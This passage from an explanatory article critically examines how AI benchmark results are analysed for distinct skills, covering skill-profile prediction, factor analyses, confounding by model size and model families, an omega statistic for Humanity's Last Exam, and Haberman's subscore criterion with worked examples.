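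They also compared estimates across question sets, which avoids that circularity. The median correlation between estimates of the same ability from two sets was 0.66. But a model that is good at everything will have high geometry estimates in both sets. A better test is whether geometry estimates from one set correlate more strongly with geometry estimates than with algebra estimates from the other. If the two correlations were 0.66 and 0.64, there would be little reason to report geometry separately.

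Most impressively, the profiles predicted answers to new questions, with AUCs of roughly 0.77 to 0.89. Zhang and colleagues compare these with AUCs of 0.50 for two baselines, one that uses only a model's overall accuracy and a standard statistical model with one ability. But both baselines give the same prediction for every new question a model faces, so they can't rank the questions and their AUC has to be 0.50.

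The full method is given the abilities each question requires, so it can learn that some types of question are harder for every model. That alone could produce a high AUC. Suppose half the questions are arithmetic, which every model gets right 90% of the time, and half are combinatorics, which every model gets right 40% of the time. A program that always rates arithmetic questions as more likely to be answered correctly would have an AUC of 0.77 while using no information about any particular model. To show that individual profiles help, the full method would have to beat a baseline that combines a model's overall ability with the average difficulty of each type of question.

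### A larger study with a stronger rival

In *SkillEval*, Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to 3,811 models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks. They used GPT-4o-mini to list the skills that each question requires, then merged more than 13,000 descriptions into 100 skills. Human annotators checked a sample of the links between skills and questions and accepted 84% of them.

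They compared the 100-skill method with a one-ability model that estimates each question's difficulty separately. On questions that both had already seen, the one-ability model predicted answers better, with an AUC of 0.862 against 0.817. This shows how much one can predict from overall ability and question difficulty alone. It doesn't prove that a single ability is enough, because the 100-skill method has to infer a question's difficulty from its text, while the one-ability model could estimate it directly from thousands of answers.

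The 100-skill profiles were very stable. When the researchers retrained the method from different starting points, the estimates for each skill correlated at 0.96. This doesn't show that the skills are distinct, because 100 measures of the same overall ability would be just as stable.

A practical test gives better evidence that models have different strengths. Arda and colleagues used the profiles to send each question to a suitable model, and at one setting beat the strongest single model by 3.7 points at 37% of its cost. If one general ability determined every answer, sending questions to other models could not beat the strongest one, so some models must do better than it on certain questions. The difference could come from knowledge, reasoning, or following the required answer format, since one of the five benchmarks tests instruction following.

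### How many dimensions do AI scores have?

Researchers can use factor analysis, which doesn't need a Q-matrix, to look for a small number of underlying dimensions that could explain why scores on different tests rise and fall together. If one dimension explains most of the pattern, researchers call it a general factor.

According to *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), Burnell and colleagues found three broad factors in 2023 and interpreted one as reasoning, whereas in 2024 Ilić and Gignac emphasised a dominant general factor with a few smaller ones. *From Benchmarks to Skills* itself analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found several skill dimensions that stayed stable when the researchers removed tasks or models.

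In two analyses from 2026, a single factor explained most of the variation in AI scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* used results from 156 models on ten well-known benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variation, and every benchmark was strongly related to it. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one dimension explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks and 19 models.

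The second paper also reports an exception, a correlation of only 0.04 between scores on HumanEval, a programming test, and scores on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. MMLU-Pro was not one of the five benchmarks behind the 90% figure. It is also missing from the paper's list of benchmarks with robust correlations, so the 0.04 may be based on very few models. Still, the result shows that the strength of a general factor depends on which tests are included.

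### How progress can hide separate skills

Recall and reasoning can look like one ability in a chemistry class where only half the pupils have studied hard. The same can happen with AI models, because newer and larger ones tend to store more facts and calculate better.

We can put numbers on this. Let a model's recall be T + A and its reasoning T + B. Here T is general progress, and A and B are independent strengths. If T has a variance of 9 across all models, and A and B each have a variance of 1, the correlation between recall and reasoning is

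9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9.

If we compare only models of similar size and date, so that the variance of T falls to 0.25, the correlation drops to 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. A and B are equally distinct in both groups, but a factor analysis of all the models would find one dominant factor.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in results from the Open LLM Leaderboard appears to be largely a proxy for model size. Kearns's alternative analysis assumes that size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, and it allows for measurement error. In this analysis, the dominant factor disappeared, and the estimated abilities predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than those from an existing method that extracts abilities from benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error. The remaining dimensions may not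 be recall and reasoning, but the result shows that a general factor in the raw scores doesn't rule out separate abilities.

Another problem is that many entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few base models. If 1,000 entries descend from a base model that is good at both facts and algebra, and 1,000 from one that is bad at both, the two skills will be strongly correlated across the 2,000 entries, but the data are closer to two independent observations than to 2,000. If one base model were good only at facts and the other only at algebra, the correlation would be negative. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping one model from each family or by analysing differences within families.

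### One factor in Humanity's Last Exam?

Stanford students Sharma, Nadela and Matteson looked for separate skills in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), whose questions range from almost pure recall to almost pure calculation. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, they analysed 29 models' answers to 428 multiple-choice questions without images. They concluded that the test measures a single general reasoning factor and that its eight subject categories are not distinct abilities.

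Their main evidence is a statistic called hierarchical omega, which came out at 0.998. It is supposed to measure how much of the variation in total scores comes from a general factor. They first fitted a model with one ability, calculated from it how strongly each question is related to that ability (its loading, λ), and then used

ω = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)].

The first term in the denominator is the general factor, and the second is variation specific to individual questions. A proper test for several factors needs a third term for abilities that only some questions share, such as recall or chemistry. A one-ability model can't provide that term, so the formula treats anything those questions share as unique to each question.

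This version of omega also approaches 1 on any long test, even one that measures two unrelated abilities. For example, suppose half of the 428 questions test recall and half test reasoning, the two abilities are unrelated, and each question has a loading of 0.7 on its own ability. If the fitted "general" ability is an even mix of the two, each question's loading on it is about 0.5, and the formula gives 0.993. The narrow confidence interval around 0.998 only shows that the calculation gives nearly the same result for different samples of models.

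The students' other checks are more informative. Subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation along the three main dimensions of the answers. After the students subtracted the general factor, questions from the same subject were barely more similar to each other than questions from different subjects. These results are reasonable evidence against treating HLE's subject scores as measures of separate skills, at least for these models and questions.

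But it doesn't separate recall from reasoning, because every subject involves both. One of the students' examples asks for the standard pitch accent of the Japanese word for "younger brother". A pronunciation dictionary could answer that, though they say retrieval can't answer such questions. A general factor across questions like this may include a good deal of recall, so calling it a "general reasoning factor" overstates what has been shown.

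Sharma and colleagues also estimated ability separately within each of the four largest subjects. The correlations with overall ability were between 0.81 and 0.87, which they call near-redundant. These correlations are hard to interpret because each subject's questions also count towards the overall estimate, which raises them, while measurement error lowers them. Even the overall estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.857 with plain accuracy, so the error was large. Many models were also close to guessing, since the mean accuracy was 17%.

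The students acknowledge that 29 models is a small sample and that they excluded eight for missing data, with reasoning models overrepresented among those eight. Public data on the rest of the exam are not much better. A measurement database hosted at Stanford has question-level results for 19 AI systems and 1,792 questions, but 61% of the results are missing and two systems have a score of zero. This is too little data to distinguish several factors with any confidence.

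### When does a subscore add information?

The statistician Shelby Haberman proposed a more direct test in 2008. It compares two ways of estimating an examinee's true subscore, which is the average they would get on many equivalent sets of questions of that kind. One estimate uses the observed subscore, and the other uses the total score. Under Haberman's rule, the observed subscore is worth reporting only if it gives the better estimate.

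A recall score based on three questions depends a lot on luck. If recall and reasoning are closely related, a total from 200 questions may be a better guide to a model's true recall, because luck affects it less.

A subscore adds value if its reliability is higher than the squared correlation between the true subscore and the observed total. Reliability is the share of the subscore's variation that isn't measurement error. Both numbers are between 0 and 1. The table shows invented cases in which a test has a recall half and a reasoning half of equal length and reliability.

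| True correlation between recall and reasoning | Reliability of each half | Accuracy of the total as a guide to recall | Does the recall score add value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | No |
| 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | Yes |
| 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | No |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 | Yes |

A subscore can therefore fail because the skills are nearly the same or because the test measures them too unreliably. The skills in the second and third rows are equally distinct, and only the reliability differs. Subscores based on three questions, as in the finance study and for two of the medical specialties, would usually have low reliability. If questions on the same concept have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the reliability of a three-question score is 0.43.

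The result also depends on which models are compared. In the earlier example, recall is T + A and reasoning is T + B. Suppose each score also has measurement error with a variance of 1.5. Across all models, the recall score then has a reliability of 0.87, and the total score's figure as a guide to recall is 0.88, so the subscore adds nothing. Among models of similar size and date, the figures are 0.45 and 0.30, so the subscore adds information. The same questions could therefore give subscores that are redundant on a public leaderboard but useful to someone choosing between two similar models. That person would still need a longer test, because a reliability of 0.45 is too low for a confident choice.
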